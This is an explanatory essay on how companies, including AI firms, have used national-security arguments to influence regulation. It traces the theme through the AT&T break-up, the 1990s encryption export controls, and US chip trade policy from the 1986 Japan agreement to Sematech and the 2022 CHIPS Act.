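# How AI companies used national-security arguments to shape regulation

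## What national-security framing is and how to recognise its effect

In a filing on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that state AI laws could impose burdens that "may hinder our economic competitiveness and undermine our national security". The state bills in question covered issues such as the security of the most capable models and liability for harm caused by AI systems. OpenAI framed them as part of a contest with China, in which a burden on American developers counts as a gain for China.

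National-security framing is the practice of presenting a policy choice as a matter of the country's safety or power, so that other considerations weigh less. It can have this effect even when the security claim is true. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading US AI companies came to use it to argue for most of what they wanted from government. Their usual version is the race argument, which holds that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and that a given policy helps or harms that lead. Companies have applied it to state laws, chip exports, freely downloadable models and the pace of AI development itself.

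Legislators considering a state bill that would make developers pay for harm their models cause would ordinarily weigh the cost of compliance against the protection the bill provides. If they come to see the bill as helping China, they must also weigh a harm to the whole country that nobody can quantify. Supporters then have to show that the bill does not weaken the nation, which is much harder than showing that it protects some customers. Defence and trade officials also gain authority over a question that used to belong to consumer agencies and state committees, as do companies with technical knowledge those officials lack.

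### How an issue becomes a security threat

Scholars of international relations call the process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It runs in steps:

1. An actor declares a threat. Somebody with standing, typically a national leader or a ministry, states that something endangers the survival of a thing people value. The theorists call that thing the referent object. Often it is the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, also lists whole economies, single industries, religious communities and local ecosystems.
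2. An audience accepts the declaration. The audience may be the public, a legislature or the officials who would have to act. If they refuse, the actor has made an attempt and nothing more.
3. Exceptional measures follow. These are steps that the ordinary rules would forbid or slow down, and the audience tolerates them because the danger seems too urgent for normal procedure.

On this account, declaring a threat is an act as well as a description. An introductory text from E-International Relations quotes the 1998 book, which compares it to "betting, giving a promise, naming a ship".

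The theorists leave aside whether the threat is real, because the process can happen in either case. Road traffic kills some 150,000 people a year in the 56 countries of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Terrorists killed about 5,300 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, yet governments treat terrorism, not road traffic, as an emergency.

Securitisation theory needs some adjustment to fit corporate lobbying. A company has little standing to declare a threat to the nation, so it does better when officials or former officials make the declaration. The exceptional measures in the classic cases are emergency powers or war, whereas an AI company may want government to refrain from regulating, or to stop someone else from regulating. Much of what follows is routine, such as licences, contact offices and meetings. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, argued that securitisation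 happens mostly through this kind of bureaucratic routine, and their argument has some merit for AI.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by Yujia He and Richard Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications on the idea of an AI cold war, along with policy papers, and concludes that securitisation largely drives the narrative. In the literature it covers, those who think the narrative is warranted argue that most AI advances have both civilian and military uses, that software is harder to keep inside a border than a missile, and that states are putting large sums into military AI. Critics argue that the narrative overstates China's abilities and helps technology firms fend off regulation, though some of them accept that the people who use the rhetoric believe it.

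### Channels and legal tools

A submission is a document a company files with a government body, such as a reply to a request for public comment, written testimony or a letter on a bill. Submissions are the best evidence of what a company wanted because they are dated and signed, and usually list the company's demands.

Executives also make the argument in person, and trade groups and allies repeat it. In 2018 a press photographer caught Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, responded to House antitrust bills in 2021 with a white paper arguing that the bills endangered national security. Twelve former senior defence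 officials followed with a similar letter. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. Not everyone accepted the argument. In an executive order that July, President Biden had already written that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

Advertising and campaign spending leave less evidence of an argument's effect. Advertisers speak to voters and usually name a danger but not a specific clause of a bill, and campaign-finance filings list donors and sums without giving reasons. These records can show that a company cared about an election or an issue, but they seldom show which argument persuaded anyone.

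Companies' requests through these channels mostly concern a few policy instruments. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge can go to a foreign country or foreign national. Officials already justify these controls on security grounds, so a company that wants looser ones has to find its own security argument. Preemption is the overriding of state laws by a federal rule on the same subject. A security argument is not enough to achieve this, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption of state AI laws "will require an act of Congress". Voluntary commitments are promises to government that have no legal force, such as a promise to let officials test a model. A company can offer them in place of law, as OpenAI did when it proposed voluntary cooperation with federal agencies in exchange for relief from state bills.

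### Four questions to put to each case

Since a security argument can be sincere, useful to the speaker and effective in any combination, it helps to ask the same things of every case:

1. What did the company ask for?
2. Which security claim supported the request?
3. Did the request come before the claim?
4. What did government then do, and why?

Asking what the company wanted keeps the focus on the specific measure. Security language is general, and a company can cite "American leadership" to support a tax credit, protection from lawsuits or a ban on a competitor's product. These measures help and harm different groups, and readers can see the difference only in the text of the request.

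The claim needs separate attention because some claims are much easier to check than others. An official can find out whether a factory supplies parts for a missile, but nobody can look up whether a liability law will make the country lose its lead, since that depends on a forecast about two economies. The claim may also support only a smaller request than the one being made. For example, a real danger may justify an exception for emergencies but not the repeal of a whole law.

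Timing is the most tempting evidence of a company's motives and the easiest to misuse. If a company argued for a policy on grounds of cost for years, then took up the security argument once officials began to worry about China, it probably borrowed the argument. The company may still be sincere, because people with several reasons for wanting something lead with the one their listener cares about, and a rival's progress can turn an old preference into a genuine worry. If officials held the security view before the company made its request, that doesn't prove good faith either, because they may have got the view from the company.

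A decision that matches a request does not prove influence. Congress passed none of the antitrust bills that the trade association attacked in 2021, but most bills fail in any Congress. Officials may have already held the same view, or acted for some other reason and used the security argument to justify the decision. Better evidence would be an official who changes position after hearing the argument, or company wording that appears in a government text. A request that fails can still affect the details of a decision, so those details matter as well as its direction.

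### The Pentagon and the telephone company, 1981–82

By the 1970s AT&T was the largest company in the world. It provided most of the local telephone service in the United States, carried long-distance calls, made equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric and did its research at Bell Laboratories. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued it for shutting out competitors, and asked the court to separate it from Western Electric and the local telephone companies. The trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan took office.

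AT&T wanted to avoid a break-up, and the Defense Department also asked for the company to be kept together. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, wrote to the Attorney General on 21 February to oppose any break-up that would disrupt the parts of the network "essential to defense command and control". He then told a Senate committee that he had urged the Justice Department to drop its suit against AT&T. His deputy put that request in writing on 8 April.

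The security claim was fairly specific. About 85 percent of the Defense Department's strategic communications ran over AT&T facilities, and AT&T alone planned the network, set its technical standards and restored it after a failure. In a study dated 30 June, Defense officials predicted "a lethal long-term effect" if a break-up ended that joint planning. This was a good reason to preserve some form of central planning, but a weaker reason to abandon an antitrust case unless, as the officials asserted, no other arrangement could provide that planning.

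AT&T's lawyers offered the study as evidence, and Harold Greene, the trial judge, held a hearing on its origins. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, found that AT&T staff had not drafted it. But Defense officials had met with AT&T staff at least three times, accepted a box of their materials and relied on them almost entirely for the technical parts, which nobody in the department seemed able to verify. The officials did not seek out any telecommunications company that favoured the break-up, and AT&T was the only private firm they allowed to review the draft. Greene still admitted the study, reasoning that the department had held this view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. He gave it less weight because of the company's obvious self-interest.

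In AT&T's case, the request came before the security claim. The company had been defending its structure since 1949 at the latest, when the Justice Department first sued to make it sell Western Electric. AT&T's own case was economic: telephone service was a natural monopoly, and profits from long-distance and business customers kept household calls cheap. The security argument came later, from the Defense Department. In 1981 the judge was impressed by how long the department had held this view. But in his opinion of August 1982 he cited evidence that AT&T had itself prepared a July 1953 letter in which an earlier Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, urged Justice to drop the first suit. At least one early statement of the department's view therefore seems to have been the company's work. Defense officials may still have been sincere in 1981, since they did depend on the network.

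The plea failed in its main aim. A task force from several cabinet departments, including Defense and Commerce but not Justice, recommended that Reagan order an end to the case, according to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. The decision stayed with William Baxter, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who had vowed to "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with A T & T*. Baxter feared that AT&T would use steady profits from regulated local service to undercut rivals in other markets. By the Center's account, Attorney General William French Smith backed him mainly because other departments had intruded on Justice's territory, so in that respect the security argument worked against AT&T.

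On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies. It kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and was freed from a 1956 settlement that had barred it from the computer business. Other factors seem to explain this outcome better than Weinberger's plea. Giving up the local companies addressed Baxter's main concern, and AT&T's executives had concluded that these were the parts they could best spare. They also feared losing at trial after Greene refused in September to dismiss the case. The online History of Computer Communications puts more weight on Congress, where AT&T faced legislation that might have been much worse than Baxter's offer.

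The Defense Department did get a national-security provision in the decree that ended the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) obliges the local companies to provide "a single point of contact" for national security and emergencies. Defense officials had complained in April that the clause came with no staff, money or authority, and the Justice Department's 142-page response to public comments had about a third of a page on national security. AT&T had more success with a narrower request in January 1983, when it asked the Federal Communications Commission, with Defense Department support and over its competitors' objections, to waive certain equipment rules in disasters and crises until the break-up took effect. The commission agreed that April.

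## Encryption in the 1990s: companies argue against a security claim

In the AT&T case, officials made a security argument on a company's behalf. A decade later, in the dispute over encryption, the government made a security claim and companies argued against it. The companies wanted to sell software abroad that foreigners could use to keep secrets from American intelligence.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits, can read it. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely ran American encryption policy, and the main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies. The government therefore treated encryption as a weapon and put encryption products on the Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

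For goods on that list, the department could take as long as it liked to decide and could refuse on broad grounds, and no court could review the refusal. The Commerce Department kept a separate list for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its officials had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and by law had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent.

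The fullest account of these export controls is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee that included a retired NSA official and a software executive who had testified against the controls. The committee concluded that the controls served both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give officials a way to inspect and influence commercial products, since every exporter had to bring its product to the government first.

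### What the 40-bit limit meant

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the government that let mass-market software with 40-bit keys move to the Commerce list, which in practice made it easy to export. Someone without the key can try every possible value. A 40-bit key has 2^40 of them, and each extra bit doubles the work.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, a search of every key would take:

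| Key length | Possible keys | Size of search compared with 40 bits | Time on the student's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 65,536 times | about 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1 × 10^26 times | more than 10^25 years |

The Congressional Research Service's history of the dispute, *Encryption Technology*, reports that a year later someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The committee found no specific analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

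The limit weakened encryption inside the United States too, although no law restricted its use there. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed 128-bit version but limited the downloadable version to the strength allowed for export, because people abroad could download it. Most of its American users used the downloadable version. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption at home.

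### How the Clipper chip was meant to work

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to allow strong encryption while preserving wiretaps. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) describes a telephone chip that the NSA had designed around a classified algorithm. *The Clipper Chip*, a technical summary by Denning (1993), gives the algorithm's key length as 80 bits, which allows about 16 million times as many keys as 56 bits.

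For each call, the chip would send the scrambled conversation along with two further items: the key for that call, which the chip scrambled with a key unique to itself, and the chip's serial number, which it scrambled with a key common to the whole family of chips. To listen in, the police would:

1. obtain a court order and record the scrambled call;
2. use the family key to read the serial number;
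3. take the number and the order to two separate custodians, each holding half of that chip's unique key;
4. combine the halves, recover the key for the call, and unscramble the conversation.

Manufacturers could choose whether to use the chip, but the White House left open whether it would restrict stronger alternatives if the plan failed. Companies objected mainly that government agencies would hold the keys, and they doubted that customers would buy such a product. Federal standards officials adopted the chip as a voluntary standard ten months later, despite what the computing society ACM (1994) called "substantial negative comment".

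The administration then proposed private custodians for the keys, and in 1996 it renamed the idea from "key escrow" to "key recovery". It kept encouraging companies to build such systems by making products that included them easier to export. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists warned that any such system would give thieves a new way to reach encrypted data.

### The industry's case

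Trade groups and research organisations put numbers on the sales that the controls might cost.

| Year | Who produced the estimate | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | US companies' revenue at risk |
| 1995 | Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | $160 million | known losses in 1993 |
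| 1995 | Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies | $3–6 billion, and a further $30–60 billion | possible loss of sales in 2000, first of encryption products, then of the computer systems that went with them |
| 1998 | Economic Strategy Institute | $35–96 billion | losses across the US economy by 2002 |

Ray Ozzie, a software executive who later sat on the National Research Council committee, presented the 1993 estimate to a House subcommittee that October. The press sometimes dropped the qualifications. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, a 1996 brief in the San Francisco Examiner, reported the top of a range of possible losses as an actual cost.

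The estimates differ widely mainly because people rarely buy software for its encryption. If a foreign bank rejects an American spreadsheet program partly because its encryption is weak, the loss attributed to encryption could be the whole price or a small part of it. The committee could not measure the affected market to within a factor of 100 and thought the estimate too uncertain to settle policy, but it accepted that the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and expected it to grow. Lost sales also overstate the harm to the country, since labour and capital can move to other work. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* estimated that all US export controls together had recently cost between $500 million and $14 billion.

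Foreign availability was a better argument, and chip makers would later use it about AI chips. If an adversary can buy an equally good product from a foreign firm, an export control denies it nothing, and an American company loses the sale. In 1997 Trusted Information Systems, a computer-security company, counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. Two years later researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them strong. In 1998 the American company Network Associates showed how easily software could cross the border. It could not export its 128-bit program, Pretty Good Privacy, but it could export a book containing the specifications. A Swiss company rebuilt the program from the book, and a Dutch firm sold it.

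A count of products does not measure their quality or how many people used them. Trusted Information Systems had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it surveyed. When the committee read the brochures, it found a British product that accepted a one-character password, though the committee had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average. It also found that very few foreign firms built encryption into everyday software, where most people would use it. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, so limits on them slowed the spread of encryption in much of the world.

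The government had a stronger case than the industry admitted. Officials conceded that a drug cartel could write its own encryption, but answered that it would still have to deal with banks and airlines, whose systems the police might be able to read. Criminals had kept using telephones through decades of wiretaps because telephones were convenient. NSA officials also argued that they had stopped criminals and terrorists by intercepting messages in time. Export controls were least effective against major powers, which made their own ciphers and did not need American software.

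The argument that widespread encryption protects the country was, like the government's, a national-security argument. Banks, power grids, telephone networks and air traffic control needed protection from spies and saboteurs, and weak encryption left them exposed. The committee added that if foreign firms took over the market, the NSA would lose its inside knowledge of the products people used. The dispute was therefore partly between two kinds of security, reading other people's messages and protecting one's own, and losing either could harm the country.

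### The 1996 report and the move to the Commerce Department

The committee published its report in May 1996. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without the classified details. This mattered because officials had often rested their case on secrets. The committee found that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended that the government:

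- pass no law against any form of encryption inside the United States;
- relax export controls step by step without abolishing them;
- make products with 56-bit keys easy to export at once;
- experiment with key escrow but not promote it aggressively.

The committee's advice was cautious and soon became outdated. The committee expected 56-bit keys to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke one for less than $250,000.

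In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, as companies had long wanted. But he kept much of the old regime, according to *Encryption Export Controls*, a legal survey by the Congressional Research Service. Commerce had to consider whether other goods were available abroad, but it did not have to do so for encryption, so the industry's best argument still had no legal force. The Justice Department gained a vote on policy. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop key recovery and showed progress every six months to renew their licences.

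In September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh went further, telling a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold in the United States. Vice President Al Gore later said this was the FBI's view and not a change of policy.

### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, brought the main court challenge. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and discuss it at open meetings. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated his right to free speech. The government replied that it was controlling the program because of what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

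Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech. She later struck down the State Department's rules, and then the Commerce Department's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* on 6 May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, the process had no firm deadlines, and a refused applicant could not go to court. The dissenting judge thought most people used source code to protect their messages and seldom to express anything.

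Other judges disagreed with Patel. In one case, the government had let the owner of some code export it as a book but not on a diskette, and a judge in Washington declined to second-guess the president on foreign policy. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its own ruling on 30 September 1999 so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they could. The court sent the case back in April 2000, and the case ended in July 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The courts therefore never finally decided whether the controls were constitutional.

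### The four questions

The companies asked to export encryption of any strength without a licence and without building in access for the police. From March 1998, more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association, lobbied for this as a coalition called Americans for Computer Privacy. The industry also backed a House bill, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, that would have limited officials to a single 15-day technical review of most products.

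The government claimed that strong encryption would prevent intelligence agencies and the police from reading intercepted communications. The companies responded that weak encryption left the country open to attack.

The government's security claim predated the companies' requests by decades. The companies seem to have made their commercial argument before their security one, since Ozzie's 1993 testimony estimated lost revenue. That suggests they borrowed the security argument, but it also became more convincing as banks and businesses moved online. Its most persuasive advocates, first the committee and later the Pentagon, had less to gain from sales.

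The government gave the companies most of what they wanted. On 16 September 1999 it announced that they could export products of any key length, after a technical review, to private customers everywhere except in seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. The final rules followed on 14 January 2000. They also allowed the export of source code that anyone could obtain without paying a royalty. Most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and exporters still had to submit products for review and report where many of them went. Officials had largely given up trying to delay strong encryption, but these requirements let them keep track of what companies were selling.

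The administration's reasons for giving way are less certain. The journalist Declan McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, noted that Attorney General Janet Reno had still been warning Congress about encryption in July. Lobbying best explains the timing. The House bill had more than 250 co-sponsors, more than half the chamber, and CIOL, a technology news site, reported that industry pressure was starting to hurt the Democrats' prospects for the 2000 election. But two House committees had rewritten the bill to keep strict controls, and Congress never passed it, so the administration was responding to the threat of a law.

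The courts probably mattered most for source code. The draft rules had not freed it from export controls, and the change followed complaints from industry and privacy groups as well as the Bernstein ruling. The availability of foreign encryption products cannot by itself explain the timing, because companies had been citing it since 1993. Their argument became stronger because key recovery would work only if most countries required it, and by the end of the decade Canada, France, Germany and others had relaxed or dropped their own rules.

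The spread of the internet probably did most to change officials' minds about security. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said of the Pentagon, "We are just as vulnerable in Cyberspace as anyone". His department needed strong commercial encryption for its own networks, which gave it a security reason to want what the companies wanted. The administration also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police deal with encryption, but no member introduced the bill.

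## Semiconductors from 1985 to 2022: companies ask for protection and subsidy

Software companies in the 1990s had to argue against a national-security claim, but American chip makers were already making such claims. These claims helped them win federal research money in the 1980s and more than $50 billion in subsidies in 2022. When chip makers first asked for help against Japan, however, they presented themselves as victims of unfair trade.

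Five executives founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977, as Japanese firms were entering their market. From 1982 its members had conflicting interests. Intel, Advanced Micro Devices and similar firms sold chips, so they gained from high prices. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T made chips mainly for their own products but also bought many more from other firms, so they wanted low prices.

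Japan's success was greatest in DRAMs, the memory chips that hold a computer's data while it works. Between 1978 and 1986 the American share of world DRAM sales fell from 70 to 20 percent, and Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75. When computer sales slumped, the price of one common DRAM fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985. Of the American firms that sold DRAMs on the open market, all but Texas Instruments and Micron stopped making them.

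### The 1985 petition and the 1986 agreement

*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) is the fullest history of the dispute. Irwin, an economist, criticized the 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan, and had worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers while officials were enforcing it. On 14 June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the U.S. government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. American firms had 83 percent of chip sales at home and 55 percent in Europe but only 11 percent in Japan, and the SIA blamed the Japanese government. It asked for a comparable share of the Japanese market and an end to dumping, the sale of goods abroad for less than their fair value. A draft had also called for limits on imports, but IBM and other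 large buyers objected. Micron, Intel and two other firms filed separate dumping complaints.

The chip companies could have sought protection under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. By Irwin's account, nobody seriously considered using it, because it would have led to the tariffs that IBM opposed and because selling more chips in Japan was not obviously a security matter. The security agencies were also divided. The Central Intelligence Agency worried about dependence on foreign chips, but one Pentagon faction wanted cheap parts from an important ally, and the Defense Department stayed neutral. The National Security Council opposed any action against Japan. Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, sometimes argued the chip makers' security case against the president's national security adviser.

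Trade politics proved enough. The trade deficit had made Congress impatient with Japan, and in May 1986 the House voted 408 to 5 to urge retaliation if talks failed. Heavy dumping duties were also close to taking effect. The two governments signed an agreement on 2 September 1986 with two main parts:

- **Price floors.** Japanese exporters reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum American price for each company every quarter. Japan also undertook, in vaguer terms, to watch prices in other countries.
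- **A market-share target.** In a secret side-letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 percent of Japanese chip sales within five years.

Japan's trade ministry could not order companies to charge more, so it pressed them to produce and export less. The SIA then accused the ministry of creating artificial shortages, although cutting supply was the obvious way to raise prices. In April 1987 Reagan decided that Japan was not honoring the agreement and imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools.

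### Who paid

Within weeks of the first price floors, the American price of a 256K DRAM, then a standard memory chip, almost doubled. The Commerce Department lowered the floors the next quarter, but the price climbed again, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later. Irwin attributes this second rise mainly to a boom in computer sales and says the Japanese production cuts made it worse.

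Japanese chip makers were among the main winners, earning perhaps $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of memory chip. Irwin reports one estimate that American chip makers gained $260 million, foreign chip makers gained $835 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion. By another estimate, computer makers lost about one job for each job saved in DRAMs. The price floors did not apply inside Japan, and Baldwin (1994) pointed out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that this gave Japanese chip users an advantage over their foreign rivals.

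American computer makers complained from the start but took more than two years to organise. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed the Computer Systems Policy Project, which later estimated the cost of encryption controls. The Trade Representative's office told the group and the SIA to settle their differences. A new agreement in June 1991 dropped the price floors and kept the 20 percent target, which foreign firms reached at the end of 1992. The American chip industry also recovered, but *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996) gives the agreement little credit and argues that American firms were right to move from memory chips to microprocessors and other specialised products.

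### The Defense Science Board's 1987 report

The security argument took shape in the Pentagon. In December 1985, six months after the SIA's petition, a senior official asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, to study the military's dependence on foreign chips. Norman Augustine, president of the weapons maker Martin Marietta, led the task force. The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) sets out its reasoning as a chain:

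1. American forces rely on superior technology to win.
2. That superiority depends on electronics, and leadership in electronics depends on chips.
3. Only firms that produce chips in high volume can keep the technical lead.
4. High volume requires commercial customers.
5. American firms are losing the commercial market, so the technical lead will soon move abroad.
6. American weapons will then depend on foreign technology, which the task force considered unacceptable.

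The fourth step turned a defence problem into a commercial one. The Pentagon bought less than 10 percent of the world's chips by value, too little to sustain an industry, so the remedy had to help companies compete for ordinary customers. Augustine acknowledged this commercial benefit in his covering letter, but wrote that it would be "an unfortunate basis for withholding" the money.

The task force had better evidence for the trend than for the danger. It found it hard to tell how many foreign chips were in weapons already in service. In the newest systems the share was up to several tens of percent, but that included chips that companies had only packaged and tested abroad. The task force also conceded that foreign chips were not a critical problem if American firms could replace them in time. That might have justified stockpiles or a reserve supplier, but the task force argued that nobody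 could replace the chips quickly once the domestic industry had gone. In explaining the trend, it put more weight on Japanese firms' higher investment, about 35 percent of sales against 20 percent in America, than on the trade practices in the SIA's petition.

Chip companies had helped make this case. The task force's listed advisers included Robert Noyce, vice chairman of Intel and a founder of the SIA, and executives from Texas Instruments, Motorola, IBM and AT&T. The Pentagon had asked for such a group because it wanted to hear from chipmakers. The report named these advisers, whereas in the AT&T case a judge had to hold a hearing to learn how a Defense Department study came about. Augustine and Noyce, who was speaking for the SIA, both appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 3 March 1987, according to the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry*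 (1987).

The task force mainly asked for a research consortium of American manufacturers. The companies would put in about $250 million to start it, and the Pentagon would add about $200 million a year for five years. In *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, McCarten accepted that dependence was a problem but thought the military was the wrong body to direct the remedy.

### Sematech

Fourteen companies set up the consortium, Sematech, in August 1987. Congress funded it through a defence bill and allowed the Pentagon to match the companies' contributions up to $100 million a year, half of what the task force had proposed. Both sellers and buyers of chips joined, including Intel, Micron, IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They had fought over price floors, but they could agree on improving manufacturing methods because that did not raise anyone's costs.

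Each member of Sematech paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and many sent engineers to a shared plant in Austin, Texas. Sematech developed production methods and equipment but could not sell chips. It admitted only American-owned firms and in 1988 turned away a US subsidiary of Hitachi. Small companies complained that the minimum fee burdened them most.

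The best-known evaluation is by Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, who asked whether members spent more or less on research because of Sematech. They set out two possibilities:

- **Commitment.** Firms hesitate to pay for research that rivals can copy. If Sematech made them do more of it together, their total spending should rise by up to 1 percent of sales, and there is a case for subsidy.
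- **Sharing.** If Sematech saved firms from each doing the same research, their total spending should fall. Firms have every reason to save money in this way without public help.

In their model of sharing, 14 equal members each pay dues of 1 percent of sales and the federal government matches the total, so the pool is worth 28 percent of one member's sales. If a pooled dollar is as useful to a member as θ dollars of its own research, the member can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales. Counting its dues, its total spending falls by 28θ − 1 percent of sales.

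Irwin and Klenow collected the accounts of 71 American chip firms for 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's 14 members. After Sematech opened, members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, while non-members' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. After adjusting for each firm's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide conditions in each year, they found that membership lowered the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A fall of 1.4 points meant about $300 million less research spending a year, or 9 percent of the sample's total. In their model, a pooled dollar need only replace about nine cents of members' own spending to produce that fall, so Sematech could save members money even at that rate.

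The result favours sharing, which weakens the economic case for the subsidy. But the method only compares members with non-members, and firms chose whether to join. If non-members also learned from Sematech, the comparison misses that benefit. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later paper in a National Research Council volume, describes the effect as small and marginally significant. That seems too dismissive, since the effect is more than twice its standard error in seven of Irwin and Klenow's eight main estimates. Their productivity estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

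Sematech's supporters also had evidence. Most executives who answered a survey by Congress's General Accounting Office were satisfied, and some had begun to buy more American equipment. Intel believed that Sematech had saved it $200–300 million through better production, for an investment of about $17 million a year. The economist Paul Romer cited Sematech as a model for other industries. Irwin and Klenow themselves found that members' profits rose relative to non-members', though the size of the gain depended on the measure.

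Sematech had mixed results as a security measure. By 1991 it was spending more than half its budget on projects with equipment makers, a group the task force had considered especially vulnerable. Micron and LSI Logic left the next year, complaining that grants to suppliers had replaced work on advanced chips. American firms did not return to DRAMs, the product the task force had worried about most. Several companies tried to start a joint DRAM maker, U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 after buyers such as Apple would not commit to buying its chips. Sematech announced in 1994 that it would stop taking Pentagon subsidies after fiscal 1997.

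### The CHIPS Act of 2022 and its conditions

By 2020 the rival was China. Supporters of new subsidies saw reliance on Taiwan as a weakness, stressing that one company there, TSMC, made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Congress created a fund for American chip factories but at first put no money in it. In July 2022 the Senate took up a bill with about $52 billion in subsidies and $24 billion in tax breaks. Critics called it corporate welfare (Carpenter 2022, *CHIPS Act opponents are making a final push to kill the bill*). The law firm White & Case's figures for the final act add up to $39 billion for factories and equipment over five years.

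Intel pressed hard for the subsidies. It delayed the groundbreaking ceremony for a $20 billion project in Ohio, and its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said that without them it would probably build in Europe. While it was seeking the subsidies, Intel also wanted to expand in China. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that in late 2021 the Biden administration rejected, on security grounds, Intel's plan to make silicon wafers in Chengdu.

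Lawmakers concluded from the security argument that if the country needed chip factories because of China, public money should not free companies to build more of them there. *Chipmakers may finally get their $52 billion in CHIPS Act government subsidies* (Gordon, 2022) describes a draft that barred recipients from making chips smaller than 28 nanometres in China. Smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips. Intel and others lobbied for the commerce secretary to set the limit instead, and one chip maker argued that a fixed number would soon be out of date. That was a fair technical point, but the change would also have moved the decision from a statute to an official whom companies could keep lobbying. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had already said that "long-term national security interests matter more than short-term profits".

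Under the act that President Biden signed in August 2022, companies that accept grants may not undertake any "material expansion" of chip production in China for ten years, except for older types of chip made mainly for the Chinese market. The newsletter ChinaTalk noted that companies could decline the money if they disliked the terms, which softened opposition. Fortune (2022) reported that a senior Korean official still expected the conditions to lead Korean chip makers to abandon several investments in China.

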